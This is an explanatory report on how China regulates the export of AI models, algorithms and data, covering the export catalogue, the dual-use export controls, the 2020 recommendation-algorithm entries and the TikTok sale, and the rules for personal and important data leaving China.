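# How China controls the export of AI models and algorithms

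## The two sets of rules on technology leaving China

China controls the export of artificial intelligence (AI) technology through two sets of rules. The technology-trade rules, based on the Foreign Trade Law, cover technology of every kind, from battery materials to gallium extraction. Their main instrument is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue), which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish together. The export-control rules, based on the Export Control Law of 2020, cover weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use items, meaning goods, services and technologies with both civilian and military uses. So far the government has dealt with AI models and algorithms under the technology-trade rules, which lawmakers wrote with patents, blueprints and factory processes in mind.

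### How an AI system crosses a border

An AI model of the current kind consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and a much smaller amount of software that does arithmetic with them. Developers find the numbers by training: a program works through enormous quantities of text or images and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's predictions improve. They measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For language models a common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

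training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is weeks of work for several thousand specialised chips. At two bytes each, the finished weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. Because a model is so expensive to train and so easy to copy, a government that wants to control its export has to ask which parts of it a foreign recipient ends up holding.

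A foreign buyer that acquires a whole AI company gets its weights, source code, training data, and the engineers who can build the next version. Chinese officials count the sale as an export even if the servers stay in Beijing. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), which opened consultation on draft AI controls, lists a change of owner or controller to a foreign party among the transfers that a company must report, along with the sale of intellectual property and the licensing of technology for use abroad.

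A code licence gives the licensee a working copy and permission to use it, usually within limits of time, territory or purpose. The value of the code depends on the system. A recommendation algorithm chooses which video or article a user sees next. Much of its value lies in the design and the training method, because a licensee with its own users can retrain the system on their behaviour. A company that licensed a large language model's code without the weights would still have to pay to train the model.

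When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone in the world can download them, run the model without the developer, retrain it for new purposes and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Users of such an open-weight model usually lack the training data and the full training code, so they can adapt the model but would struggle to recreate it from scratch.

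A company can also install a model on a server abroad. The weights have then left China, and whoever controls the server holds them. A customer that runs the model in its own data centre can in principle copy the weights, but if the Chinese developer runs the model in its own cloud, outsiders see only what the developer allows.

When a customer uses a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, the weights stay on the provider's computers. The customer receives only answers, and the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Some capability still gets out, because a customer can collect many answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

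Under China's draft controls, installing a restricted model abroad would count as a technology export, but offering it through API calls, apps or web pages would not. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) spokesperson drew this distinction in October 2026, saying that the core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

Staff who move take what they remember, such as which experiments failed, how the team mixed its data, and which settings kept a long training run stable. Licence offices cannot inspect what people remember, and the government has turned to controlling the people themselves. Since 15 September 2026, the State Council's Decree No. 841 on entry and exit has allowed the commerce ministry and other authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken the export-control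 or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. In *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026), the law firm CMS expects this to make Chinese companies more cautious about technology deals and foreign partners wait longer for them.

### The Foreign Trade Law and the export catalogue

China's legislature adopted the Foreign Trade Law in 1994 and has revised it several times, most recently in December 2025. The current text, available in English in China IP Law Update's *China's National People's Congress Releases Foreign Trade Law With IP Chapter*, took effect on 1 March 2026. Under article 16, goods and technology may leave China freely unless a law or regulation provides otherwise. Most technology is in this free class, and exporters only have to register the contract. A company that refuses to register a contract after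 a warning risks a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). Exporters of restricted technology need a licence under article 21, and nobody may export prohibited technology.

Article 18 lists twelve broad grounds for moving a technology out of the free class. The first covers national security, the public interest and public morality. Others include the protection of health, a domestic shortage, and the establishment of a particular domestic industry. The last is any other circumstance that makes a restriction necessary. Under article 20, the commerce ministry and other departments publish catalogues based on these grounds. The article also lets them, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily ban or restrict a technology that no catalogue lists.

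Two changes in the 2025 revision matter for AI. According to a comparison of the old and new wording in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*, the government could previously only "restrict or prohibit" a trade, but may now also "take other necessary measures". The open-ended twelfth ground is also new. Commerce Minister Wang Wentao told legislators that one aim of the revision was to "enrich and improve the legal toolbox for external struggles".

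The ministry used the new text within eight months. On 16 October 2026, while the draft AI controls were still out for comment, it ordered companies to report any export of the technologies in the draft before carrying it out. The spokesperson cited articles 18 and 20 as the basis, in answers reprinted by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). This pre-export registration is neither a ban nor a licence, so it probably depends on the phrase about other necessary measures, though the spokesperson did not specify the wording. Under article 73, a company that ignores such a measure faces the same penalties as one that exports restricted technology without a licence.

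*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows how the catalogue is organized. Each entry has a code ending in J for prohibited or X for restricted, after the Chinese words *jinzhi* and *xianzhi*, followed by numbered control points that specify which techniques it covers. In July 2025, for instance, the two ministries added five control points on lithium extraction to an existing entry on non-ferrous metallurgy and left the rest of the field unrestricted. The government added recommendation algorithms in the same way in 2020, as control points under information processing.

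The catalogue opens with its own principles for listing a technology, which are narrower than those in article 18. They cover national security, the public interest, morality, health, the environment, and the requirements of other laws and of treaties, but not the promotion of domestic industry. The ministries' practice suggests that they consider China's industrial position anyway. CSET's translators read the battery entries of July 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in those technologies, and the ministry's spokesperson said in October 2026 that it removes technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. Security alone would give the ministries less reason to follow the technological frontier so closely, although outdated technologies may also be less dangerous.

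A lower-ranking text, the State Council's *Administrative Regulations on Technology Import and Export* (2020), defines what counts as an export. The regulations date from 2001, and the council last amended them in November 2020. Article 2 defines technology export as transferring technology from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. Its examples are assigning or licensing a patent, transferring technical secrets and providing technical services, but it also covers transfer "by other means", which lets officials apply the definition to a file of model weights.

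### Applying for a licence

The exporter must first classify its own technology by comparing what it plans to transfer with the control points in the catalogue. If nothing matches, it registers the contract and goes ahead. The exporter is responsible for any mistake in the classification.

If the technology matches a control point in the restricted part, the company applies to its province's commerce office, which handles cases under authority from the commerce ministry. According to the law firm Fieldfisher, that office reviews the application together with the local science and technology department. Science officials assess the technology, while commerce officials assess the trade. The regulations allow 30 working days for a decision. Technology that may involve state secrets must also pass a separate secrecy review.

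An applicant approved at this stage receives a letter of intent, which it needs before it can begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party and sign a contract. It still cannot export the technology. It must then submit the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical documents that will leave China and proof of both parties' legal status. Officials check that the contract is genuine and decide within 15 working days. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence.

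Importers of restricted technology may sign a contract first and submit it with their application, and the ministry then decides on both together within 40 working days. Exporters do not have this option. On paper, the official steps for an export take about nine weeks, plus the negotiation between them. The order of the steps matters more than their length, because the government learns of a deal before the parties have settled a price and can refuse it without having to break a signed contract. If the ministries add a technology to the catalogue while a company is already deep in talks with a foreign buyer, the talks have to stop until the company receives a letter of intent. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, found itself in this position in August 2020.

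The penalties in article 73 apply where no other law or regulation sets its own. The ministry orders the exporter to correct the violation and confiscates the illegal gains. If the gains exceed 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), it also imposes a fine of one to five times that amount; otherwise, the fine is up to 500,000 yuan. Before the revision, an exporter with little or no gain faced a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The authorities may also refuse the offender's licence applications for three years or bar it from the relevant trade for one to three years, and serious cases go to the criminal courts.

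These fines suit companies that sell technology better than those that give it away. A developer that published restricted weights for free would have no gains to multiply, so its fine could not exceed 500,000 yuan, which is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model. The ban on trading, the threat of prosecution and the power to keep its staff in the country would matter much more.

### The Export Control Law and the dual-use regulations

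The Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, brought military goods, nuclear items, dual-use items and related technical data under one statute. The State Council's Regulations on Export Control of Dual-Use Items took effect on 1 December 2024 and replaced several older control lists with a single one.

Licensing under these rules depends on the buyer as much as on the item. An exporter must submit documents that identify the end user and the end use, and the end user must promise not to change the use or pass the item on without the ministry's permission. Officials weigh the sensitivity of the item, the destination and the exporter's record, and have 45 working days to decide. An exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, or should know, that the item could endanger national security or be used in weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The fines are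 far heavier than in the Foreign Trade Law. An unlicensed export worth 500,000 yuan or more brings a fine of five to ten times the value of the business, and even with no turnover the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan.

The ministry can also act against named buyers. It keeps a watch list of end users whose use of an item it cannot verify, and exporters who sell to them lose access to simplified licences. It also keeps a stricter control list, and nobody may export dual-use items to an organisation on it, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026), which was explaining measures against Japanese organisations in February 2026. The ministry listed another 20 Japanese entities on 29 June. That announcement, as translated by the newsletter Sinocism (2026), also forbids organisations and individuals outside China to pass them dual-use items of Chinese origin. Exporters can still apply for permission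 in special circumstances. In July the ministry added 14 European Union entities and said it was responding to the EU's listing of Chinese ones, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control* (2026).

Article 49 of the dual-use regulations is the broadest basis for China's ban on transfers between foreigners. It lets the commerce ministry demand compliance from people abroad who transfer Chinese dual-use items, foreign products that contain them, or foreign products made with Chinese technology to destinations or recipients that the ministry specifies. Cui Fan, a trade-law professor in Beijing whose essay appears in translation in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, dates the first use of this power to 9 October 2025, when the ministry applied it to rare earths. The ministry suspended that measure a month later for a year, as part of a truce with Washington.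 Cui calls the approach measured because the ministry has to decide case by case whether to apply the rules abroad. He sits on an expert group that advises the ministry, and his essay defends its policy, but his account of how the power works follows the wording of the article.

Article 48 of the Export Control Law allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country or region that abuses export controls in a way that endangers China's national security and interests. Article 10 of the Foreign Trade Law similarly allows reciprocal measures against countries that impose discriminatory trade restrictions on China. Officials can therefore answer a foreign control with a Chinese one under either set of rules, without claiming that the technology is dangerous.

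### Where the rules overlap

Some technologies could fall under both sets of rules. In that case, special laws or regulations on dual-use items prevail under Article 80 of the Foreign Trade Law. MOFCOM's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue of Technologies* (2025) also treats dual-use technologies separately. In practice, the two sets of rules differ in what counts as an export. According to Cui, the technology-trade rules have so far covered only transfers across the border. Under the Export Control Law, providing controlled technology to a foreign person or organisation inside China also counts as an export, which trade lawyers call a deemed export.

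If a French engineer joins an AI laboratory in Shanghai and gets access to the weights of its best model, the catalogue's rules do not count this as technology leaving China. If the government put that model on the dual-use list, the laboratory would need a licence before giving the engineer access.

The ministry has already done this with many rare-earth techniques, which had been in the export catalogue for years before it added them to the dual-use list as well in October 2025. According to Cui, the main effect was to cover deemed exports. The ministry also suspended this measure the following month, but it shows how officials could tighten control over AI without writing a new law. Cui also reports that the authorities have begun to study how to coordinate the two systems better, and that the State Council put an amendment of the technology import and export regulations on its preparatory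 list for 2025.

The government has used the catalogue for AI models and algorithms, both in 2020 and in the October 2026 draft, and the Export Control Law for machines that AI may steer. On 30 November 2026 it announced controls on certain items for legged robots, in force from 29 December. The ministry justified the controls in its published answers, *商务部新闻发言人就对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制答记者问* (2026), on the grounds that such items can be used in reconnaissance and bomb disposal. In August the ministry had placed drones, their key parts and related technology exported to the United States under stricter case-by-case review, as CMS also reports.

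No official has explained this division of labour in public, but the catalogue has advantages for a government that wants its AI companies to sell abroad. It does not restrict foreign staff or foreign API customers. It does not require officials to classify a general-purpose chatbot as a military item, which could deter customers. It also names no country as a target, and the ministry insists that its revisions are not aimed at any, whereas the drone measure singles out the United States. If officials want to favour or pressure one country, they have to do so through individual licences, where they have wide discretion and outsiders can see little.

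### Who decides

Provincial officials handle ordinary cases from start to finish, while the two ministries in Beijing decide what the catalogue contains. Within the commerce ministry, the Bureau of Security and Control handles the work on AI. It issued Announcement No. 48 and collected the public comments on it. According to Cui, the rare-earth measures of October 2025 also fall within the bureau's field. The officials who drafted the AI entries therefore work alongside those who run the export-control rules and know both sets of tools.

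Other agencies also have authority when a transfer involves more than technology. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the rules on sending data abroad, which can apply to a training set or to user records acquired with a company. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, houses the office that reviews foreign investments for national security, so a foreign purchase of an AI company may need that office's clearance as well as a technology-export licence. The agencies apply different tests, and a licence from one does not bind another.

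Officials above the usual licensing authorities decide the most prominent cases. A temporary ban on a technology outside the catalogue needs the State Council's approval. The sale of TikTok's American business went higher, to negotiations between governments. Chinese and American trade teams reached a framework agreement on it in Madrid in September 2025, during talks that also covered barriers to investment. Once negotiators have settled a matter at that level, provincial officials have little left to decide when they review the licence application.

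## 2020 to 2024: recommendation algorithms enter the export catalogue

In August 2020 President Donald Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days, and his administration threatened to ban the app by mid-September. The administration feared that ByteDance would pass data on American users to the Chinese authorities, AP's *Chinese govt complicates TikTok sale ordered by US govt* reported. TikTok denied that it was a security risk and sued to stop the ban. By the end of August, Microsoft and Walmart were bidding together against a group led by Oracle, according to Caixin Global's *Spoiler Alert as Beijing Potentially Blocks Sale of TikTok's US Business* (2020). The sale also covered TikTok's operations in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, TechCentral reported.

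### The change of 28 August

On the evening of Friday 28 August, during these talks, the two ministries published a revised export catalogue that took effect at once. It was their first revision in 12 years and, as Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* notes, only the second since the catalogue began in 2001. Baker McKenzie's *China Amends Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* counts 23 new categories of restricted technology, changes to 21 existing ones and nine removals. Most of the changes had nothing to do with the internet, and the ministries' list of them begins with microbial fertiliser, silkworms and synthetic caffeine. But the ministries also added five control points on AI under an existing entry on information processing.

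The next day the state news agency Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade-law professor who advises the commerce ministry. He said that two of the new points, on personalised recommendation and on AI interfaces, might concern ByteDance, which should apply for approval if it planned to export such technology. In the English version, CGTN's *Expert* (2020), he said that ByteDance's foreign business relied on its engineers in China, who kept supplying companies overseas with the latest core algorithms. He called this a typical export of technical services. A buyer of TikTok would need the code, or the right to use it, and probably continuing help from China.

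Cui advised ByteDance to consider suspending substantive negotiations until it had completed the procedure, because of the letter-of-intent rule.

### What the AI entries covered

Control point 21 mattered most. Its full text, as translated in CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog*, is "Personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis." An official could apply that to the ranking system of almost any shopping site, news app or music service, because the ministries set no threshold for users, accuracy or computing power. They did set thresholds for some other technologies, such as supercomputers, where the 2020 entry began at 130 billion operations a second.

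Point 18 covered "artificial intelligence (AI) interactive interface technology", such as speech recognition, microphone arrays, wake words and "interactive understanding". These are parts of a voice assistant and are loosely connected to TikTok. Point 17 covered speech synthesis, from the design of the recordings to the statistical models. Points 19 and 20 covered software that scores a pupil's pronunciation and software that marks exam papers. Apart from recommendation, the list resembles the product range of a speech and education company such as iFlytek.

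None of the five points mentions model weights, training compute or large language models. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 language model only three months earlier, and few governments yet thought of licensing such systems. An official could have tried to classify a chatbot under "interactive understanding", but the examples listed near it all concern speech. The points also leave out user data, which China handles under separate rules. They restrict technology rather than finished services, so people abroad could keep using TikTok without anyone applying for a licence. ByteDance might still have needed a licence to supply algorithms to its foreign subsidiaries, if Cui was right to call that an export.

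### What a buyer would get without the algorithm

A recommendation algorithm consists of code, trained weights and a constant supply of user data. Han Kun, explaining a later version of the control point, breaks the code's procedure into steps. The system builds a profile of each user from past behaviour, sorts videos by their features and matches videos to users. A real-time component records what the user is doing now, such as swiping away after two seconds, and adjusts the next choice. Serving millions of people at once also requires software that spreads the work over many computers.

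The weights store what the system has learned from past viewing. With them it can predict, for one user and one video, the chance of a like or a share and the number of seconds the person will watch. The code then combines the predictions into a score. A common form is a weighted sum:

score = a × P(like) + b × P(share) + c × expected seconds watched

The operator chooses the weights a, b and c, which apply to likes, shares and seconds watched. Suppose they are 1, 3 and 0.1. A video with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a share and 20 expected seconds of viewing scores 2.13. A second video, with chances of 20% and 5% but only 8 expected seconds, scores 1.15 and ranks lower. If the operator raises b from 3 to 30, the scores become 2.4 and 2.5, and the second video ranks higher. The operator can therefore change what people across a country watch by editing one number, which is one reason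 American officials cared about control of the algorithm as well as the data.

The user data records who watched what and for how long. New videos and trends appear every day, so the company has to retrain the weights continually, and a copy that isn't retrained soon becomes outdated.

If ByteDance sold TikTok's app, brand, accounts and viewing records, but neither the code nor the weights of its recommendation system, the buyer would have to write its own system and train it on the records. Microsoft or Oracle could do that, but the feed would change. This would harm TikTok more than a social network that mainly shows posts from friends, because most of what TikTok's users see comes from strangers whom the system has picked. If ByteDance also handed over the code but not the weights, the buyer could retrain the system and come fairly close to the original. Even a full copy would drift away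 from ByteDance's version over time unless the Chinese engineers kept sending updates, a service that Cui said would need a licence.

### How the sale stalled

On 30 August, ByteDance said it would strictly comply with the revised catalogue, according to TechNode's *Bytedance to obey China tech export rule as TikTok sale nears* (2020). On 3 September, the commerce ministry stressed its right to approve or block sales of technology abroad, as Bloomberg's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020) reported. Within another week, ByteDance was asking Washington for more time and for permission to restructure the deal. A TikTok insider told the Chinese outlet Sina Tech that Beijing's intervention had prompted the request, according to CnTechPost's *TikTok reportedly in talks with US to postpone sale* (2020).

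Anonymous sources told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that Chinese officials believed a forced sale would make both ByteDance and China look weak. Two of the sources said Beijing was willing to use the catalogue to delay any deal. ByteDance replied that the government had never suggested closing TikTok in the United States or anywhere else.

In mid-September ByteDance turned Microsoft down and proposed instead that Oracle host American user data and take a minority stake alongside Walmart. ByteDance said it would transfer no algorithms or technology, although Oracle could inspect the source code. It still applied for an export licence. In MOFCOM's *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of Commerce (September 24, 2020)* (2020), spokesman Gao Feng confirmed that Beijing's municipal commerce bureau had received the application and would handle it according to law. No decision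 appears to have become public.

The catalogue change helped to push the TikTok talks away from a full sale, but American courts and the presidential election ended the matter before China had to grant or refuse a licence. Judges blocked the US ban on the app in autumn 2020, the deadline for the sale passed in December without enforcement, and President Joe Biden withdrew the ban in June 2021.

### A routine update or a veto

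At his briefing on 3 September, Gao called the revision a routine adjustment and said it had no connection with TikTok. *'No bias in tech export curbs'* (Zhong, 2020) reported the ministry's case that the catalogue was overdue for revision. The previous version dated from 2008, and China's technology exports had risen from $20 billion in 2013 to $32.1 billion in 2019. The government had also published draft revisions in July 2018, two years before Trump's order.

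The entry numbers also support Gao. According to the catalogue's format notes, the first two digits of an entry's code give the year in which the ministries announced its inclusion, but the entries they added in August 2020 begin with 18. The new drone entry, for instance, was 184012X until the ministries renumbered it 203912X in December 2023. Officials most likely prepared these entries for the 2018 draft and published them in 2020 without changing the codes.

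This does not settle the matter for the recommendation algorithm, which has no year code of its own because the ministries inserted it as a point under an old entry. Points 17 to 20 each have a bracketed list of the techniques they cover, which suggests that specialists had worked on them. Point 21, the recommendation algorithm, is only a short phrase. This would fit a late addition, but it is weak evidence by itself because short control points are common in the catalogue. In the remarks that Zhong reports, Gao did not say whether the point had been in the 2018 draft.

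Chinese officials were interested in recommendation algorithms before the TikTok dispute. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces this interest to 2017, when officials became alarmed that the algorithm of Toutiao, a news app that ByteDance also owned, was weakening the Communist Party's power to decide which stories readers saw. This concern about domestic news explains why officials knew the technology well, but it does much less to explain why they would restrict its export.

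The timing is the best evidence that the update was meant as a veto over the sale. The ministries had left the draft unfinished for two years, then published the final text two weeks after the sale order, with immediate effect. Within a day, Xinhua named ByteDance in an interview with an academic. The CSET translators thought the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale, but keeping its options open by quoting an academic instead of an official. Caixin Global's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020) called the update one of China's first major pushbacks against Trump's campaign beyond verbal protest. *China's updated rule on tech exports 'to better protect firms'* (He, 2020), in the state-run China Daily, quoted experts who said the rule gave Beijing "a precise lever" over harmful transfer deals.

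ByteDance may also have helped prompt the government to intervene. Reuters' *TikTok troubles narrow gap between Beijing and ByteDance* reported that founder Zhang Yiming's team had sought an informal meeting with China's ambassador in Washington to get advice. The meeting never happened, but officials took the request as a sign that the company was open to help. Reuters did not establish that this led to the catalogue change.

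The two readings are compatible. Most plausibly, officials had long planned a revision and finished it when they needed it. The TikTok sale almost certainly determined the date and may also have determined point 21, though the evidence for that is thinner. Either way, companies planning to sell technology abroad learned that the ministries could add a control point on a Friday evening and apply it to a deal already in negotiation.

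### The 2023 statement and the narrower catalogue

On 30 December 2022 the ministries published another draft and invited comments until 28 January, according to Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022). While they worked on the final text, foreign media reported that Washington would again force a sale of TikTok. On 23 March 2023, the day TikTok's chief executive testified before Congress, a journalist asked the commerce ministry for its view. According to MOFCOM's transcript (2023), spokeswoman Shu Jueting said that China would "resolutely oppose" a forced sale if the reports were true. She added that a sale or divestiture "involves technology export", that ByteDance would have to go through licensing, and that the government would decide according to law.

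In 2020 the ministry had denied any connection between the catalogue and TikTok and left a professor to explain one. Now its spokeswoman named the company and said the licensing rules applied to it. She did not say that the government would refuse a licence, so a deal was still possible.

The final catalogue came out on 21 December 2023. Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) counts 34 deletions, four additions and 37 modifications, which reduced the list from 164 items to 134. Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023) reports that 24 of the 134 were prohibited and 110 restricted. The items the ministries removed included medical diagnostic equipment and a technique for extracting and recognising targets in images. They banned the export of ethically controversial gene editing of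 human sperm, eggs and embryos, and added restrictions on laser radar, hybrid crops and machinery for loading bulk cargo.

Han Kun's review of the drafts shows that industry had considerable influence on the final catalogue. The December 2022 draft restricted all laser radar for vehicles, which would have covered the sensors that Chinese firms sell to carmakers around the world. The final version restricts only laser radar above certain performance levels, such as a range of more than two kilometres, and industry experts said that no automotive product on the market reached those levels. Solar companies planning factories abroad persuaded the ministries to drop a proposed entry on silicon wafers.

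The AI points changed as follows:

| Technology | August 2020 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | Any system "based on data analysis" | Same phrase, plus a list of component techniques and a reference to massive data |
| AI interactive interfaces | Any language | Only those specialised for Chinese or China's minority languages |
| Speech synthesis | Any language | Only specialised for Chinese or minority languages |
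| Automatic exam marking | Any language | Only specialised for Chinese or minority languages |
| Scoring of spoken language | Restricted | No longer listed |
| Machine translation | Between Chinese and foreign languages, with no quality threshold | Only from Chinese into foreign languages, above 4.5 out of 5 on a quality score |

The language limits undid much of what the ministries had added in 2020, when they extended an existing restriction on Chinese speech synthesis to cover any language. The new wording was also a poor fit for large language models, which Chinese companies were by then releasing in quick succession. A model that handles Chinese, English and computer code is hard to describe as specialised for Chinese, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it needed no licence to export one.

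Recommendation is the exception to this loosening. The ministries kept the point and listed what it covers: learning users' preferences, sensing them in real time, modelling the features of content, matching content to users, and the large-scale computing that supports all of this. Han Kun observes that these are steps in a single service rather than separate kinds of recommendation, and that the list is open-ended. The firm also takes the reference to continuous training on "massive data" as a sign that regulators care mainly about algorithms with very large numbers of users, although no rule defines how much data is massive. This wording may have given a small online shop some room, but it gave ByteDance none, because the list describes its business almost step by step. The ministries left the AI points unchanged when they added battery technologies in July 2025, as CSET's later translation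 shows.

### The American law of 2024

On 24 April 2024 Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, to divest TikTok's American business. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if a sale was well advanced. After the deadline, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available would face fines of up to $5,000 per user.

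For a sale to count under the act, the president had to determine that no foreign adversary, a category that includes China, still controlled the app. The act also barred any continuing operational relationship between the American business and ByteDance, specifically including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm and agreements to share data. The September 2020 arrangement, under which ByteDance would have kept the algorithm and Oracle would have inspected it, would not have qualified.

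The act and the Chinese catalogue together left ByteDance with few options. The act barred it from keeping the algorithm and running it for TikTok's new owner, and the catalogue required a Chinese licence to hand the algorithm over. Both allowed ByteDance to sell TikTok without the algorithm, but that would have lowered the price and changed the product, because the buyer would have had to build a replacement.

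ByteDance said within days that it had no plan to sell TikTok. On 7 May the two companies asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the law, mainly on free-speech grounds. They also argued that a sale on the act's terms was impossible. They said that an American TikTok cut off from the rest of the world would lose much of its content, and that new engineers would need years to master millions of lines of code and would depend on ByteDance's internal software, which the act would bar them from using. They added that the Chinese government had made clear it would not permit a sale of the recommendation engine.

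ByteDance had an obvious interest in telling the court that it was not free to sell, and its claim went further than the commerce ministry's public statements. Still, the threat that China would refuse an export licence was credible enough to affect the price of any bid, and the government could maintain that threat without ruling on an application. The appeals court upheld the law on 6 December 2024, six weeks before the deadline. By September 2025 the Chinese and US governments were negotiating over TikTok themselves, alongside tariffs, semiconductors and rare earths (Internet Governance Project, *Identity Politics*, 2025).

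## 2021 to 2025: rules on sending data abroad

The export catalogue covered ByteDance's algorithm but not the viewing records it learned from. Three statutes govern data that leaves China. The legislature adopted the Cybersecurity Law in 2016, then the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law in 2021, which took effect on 1 September and 1 November of that year. China still has no general AI law. Legislators did not write these three statutes for AI, but they apply to any AI system that involves personal information, important data or network security, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains.

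### How the three laws fit together

The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone in China who owns or runs a network or provides services over one, but its rule on storing and exporting data covers only operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks. These operators must store in China the personal information and important data they collect there, and need a government assessment before they send any of it abroad. The Data Security Law covers data of every kind and ranks it by the harm a leak or misuse could do. The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about identifiable people and gives companies three ways to export it.

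A company exports data when it sends a file to a foreign recipient, and also when it lets someone abroad read data on a server in China. In *从资本出境到能力出境* (2026), Ning Xuanfeng, Wu Han and other lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons consider such lasting remote access to be the risk that Chinese companies with foreign subsidiaries underestimate most often.

Fines for breaking the data-export rules are larger than those for breaking the technology-trade rules. Illegally exporting important data can cost a company up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), and a serious breach of the personal information law can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. These fines do not depend on what the company earned from the transfer, so they could hurt a developer that gives its work away.

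### Important data and core data

Regulations in force since January 2025 define important data as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety if leaked, altered, destroyed or misused. The data must also concern particular fields, groups or regions, or reach a certain precision and scale. One person's medical record would not qualify, but Beijing's list of important data includes the treatment records of 100,000 people. The list also includes street images that could reveal the location of a military site.

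Core data is regulated more strictly than important data. Article 21 of the Data Security Law defines it as data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests. The current rules on export routes mention only personal information and important data, so they give companies no ordinary way to send core data abroad.

A national coordination body oversees the identification of important data, while ministries and regional governments draw up detailed catalogues for their own fields. Companies must check their data against these catalogues and declare any important data they find. Cory (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, also lists the national committee for information security standards among the main institutions. The committee's 2024 standard on classifying data gives companies and ministries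 a common set of factors to consider.

The catalogues have come slowly. The first rules for cars listed types of important data but often gave no quantities and did not tie the data to a business use. As a result, companies struggled to export some data that had little to do with security, according to Han Kun. Eight ministries published more precise criteria only in early 2026. In June 2026, three departments were still promoting a national standard for identifying important data in industry and telecoms, Yicai (2026) reported.

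The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, dealt with the delay through its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), which took effect on 22 March 2024. Under article 2, a company does not have to treat its data as important for export purposes unless a ministry or region has told the company that the data is important or published a notice saying so.

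### Three routes for personal data

The 2024 provisions also raised the thresholds for personal data, which are based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. Sensitive personal information includes health, religion, bank accounts, biometrics, precise movements and any information about children under 14.

| Data exported this year | Route |
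|---|---|
| Any important data | Government security assessment |
| 1 million people or more, not sensitive | Government security assessment |
| 10,000 people or more, sensitive | Government security assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, not sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 10,000 people, sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Fewer than 100,000 people, not sensitive | None |

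Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any amount of personal data, unless an exemption applies. Before March 2024, a company that held personal data on a million people needed an assessment to export data about any of them. Other companies needed one once they had exported personal data about 100,000 people, or sensitive personal data about 10,000, since the start of the previous year.

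For a security assessment, the company first analyses the risks itself, then sends its report and its agreement with the foreign recipient to the national regulator through the provincial internet office. Officials consider whether the transfer is necessary, how much data it involves, how well the recipient can protect the data, and what the law of the destination country allows. They have 45 working days after accepting the case and can take longer if it is complicated. An approval lasts three years, and the company can apply to extend it.

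The standard contract is quicker because officials do not have to approve the transfer first. The exporter and the recipient sign the regulator's template, which holds the recipient to Chinese standards of protection, and the exporter files it with the provincial office within ten working days after it takes effect.

With certification, an accredited body examines the exporter and the recipient and issues a certificate valid for three years. This suits corporate groups that exchange data constantly. The measures governing certification were the last to take effect, on 1 January 2026. The regulator plans to expand the use of certification under its work plan for 2026 to 2030, according to MLex's *China maps out tougher personal-data protections, more efficient cross-border regime*.

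According to regulatory guidance reported in MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026), a company using a contract or certificate must file for an assessment once it has sent abroad the data of more than 1 million people in a year, or the sensitive data of more than 10,000. The assessment also covers data the company has already sent under the contract or certificate. A company may not split a transfer into smaller parts to stay under a threshold.

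Several kinds of transfer need none of the three routes. A company may send personal data needed to carry out a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking, to manage its staff under lawful employment rules, or to protect someone's life or property in an emergency. It may also process foreign people's data in China and send it back, if it adds no personal or important data from China. Data from trade, manufacturing and academic cooperation is also exempt if it contains neither personal information nor important data. A company sending personal data under an exemption must still tell people about the transfer, obtain their consent where the law requires it, and assess the effect on them. In July 2026 the regulator issued guidance on what valid consent must contain, according to Li's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

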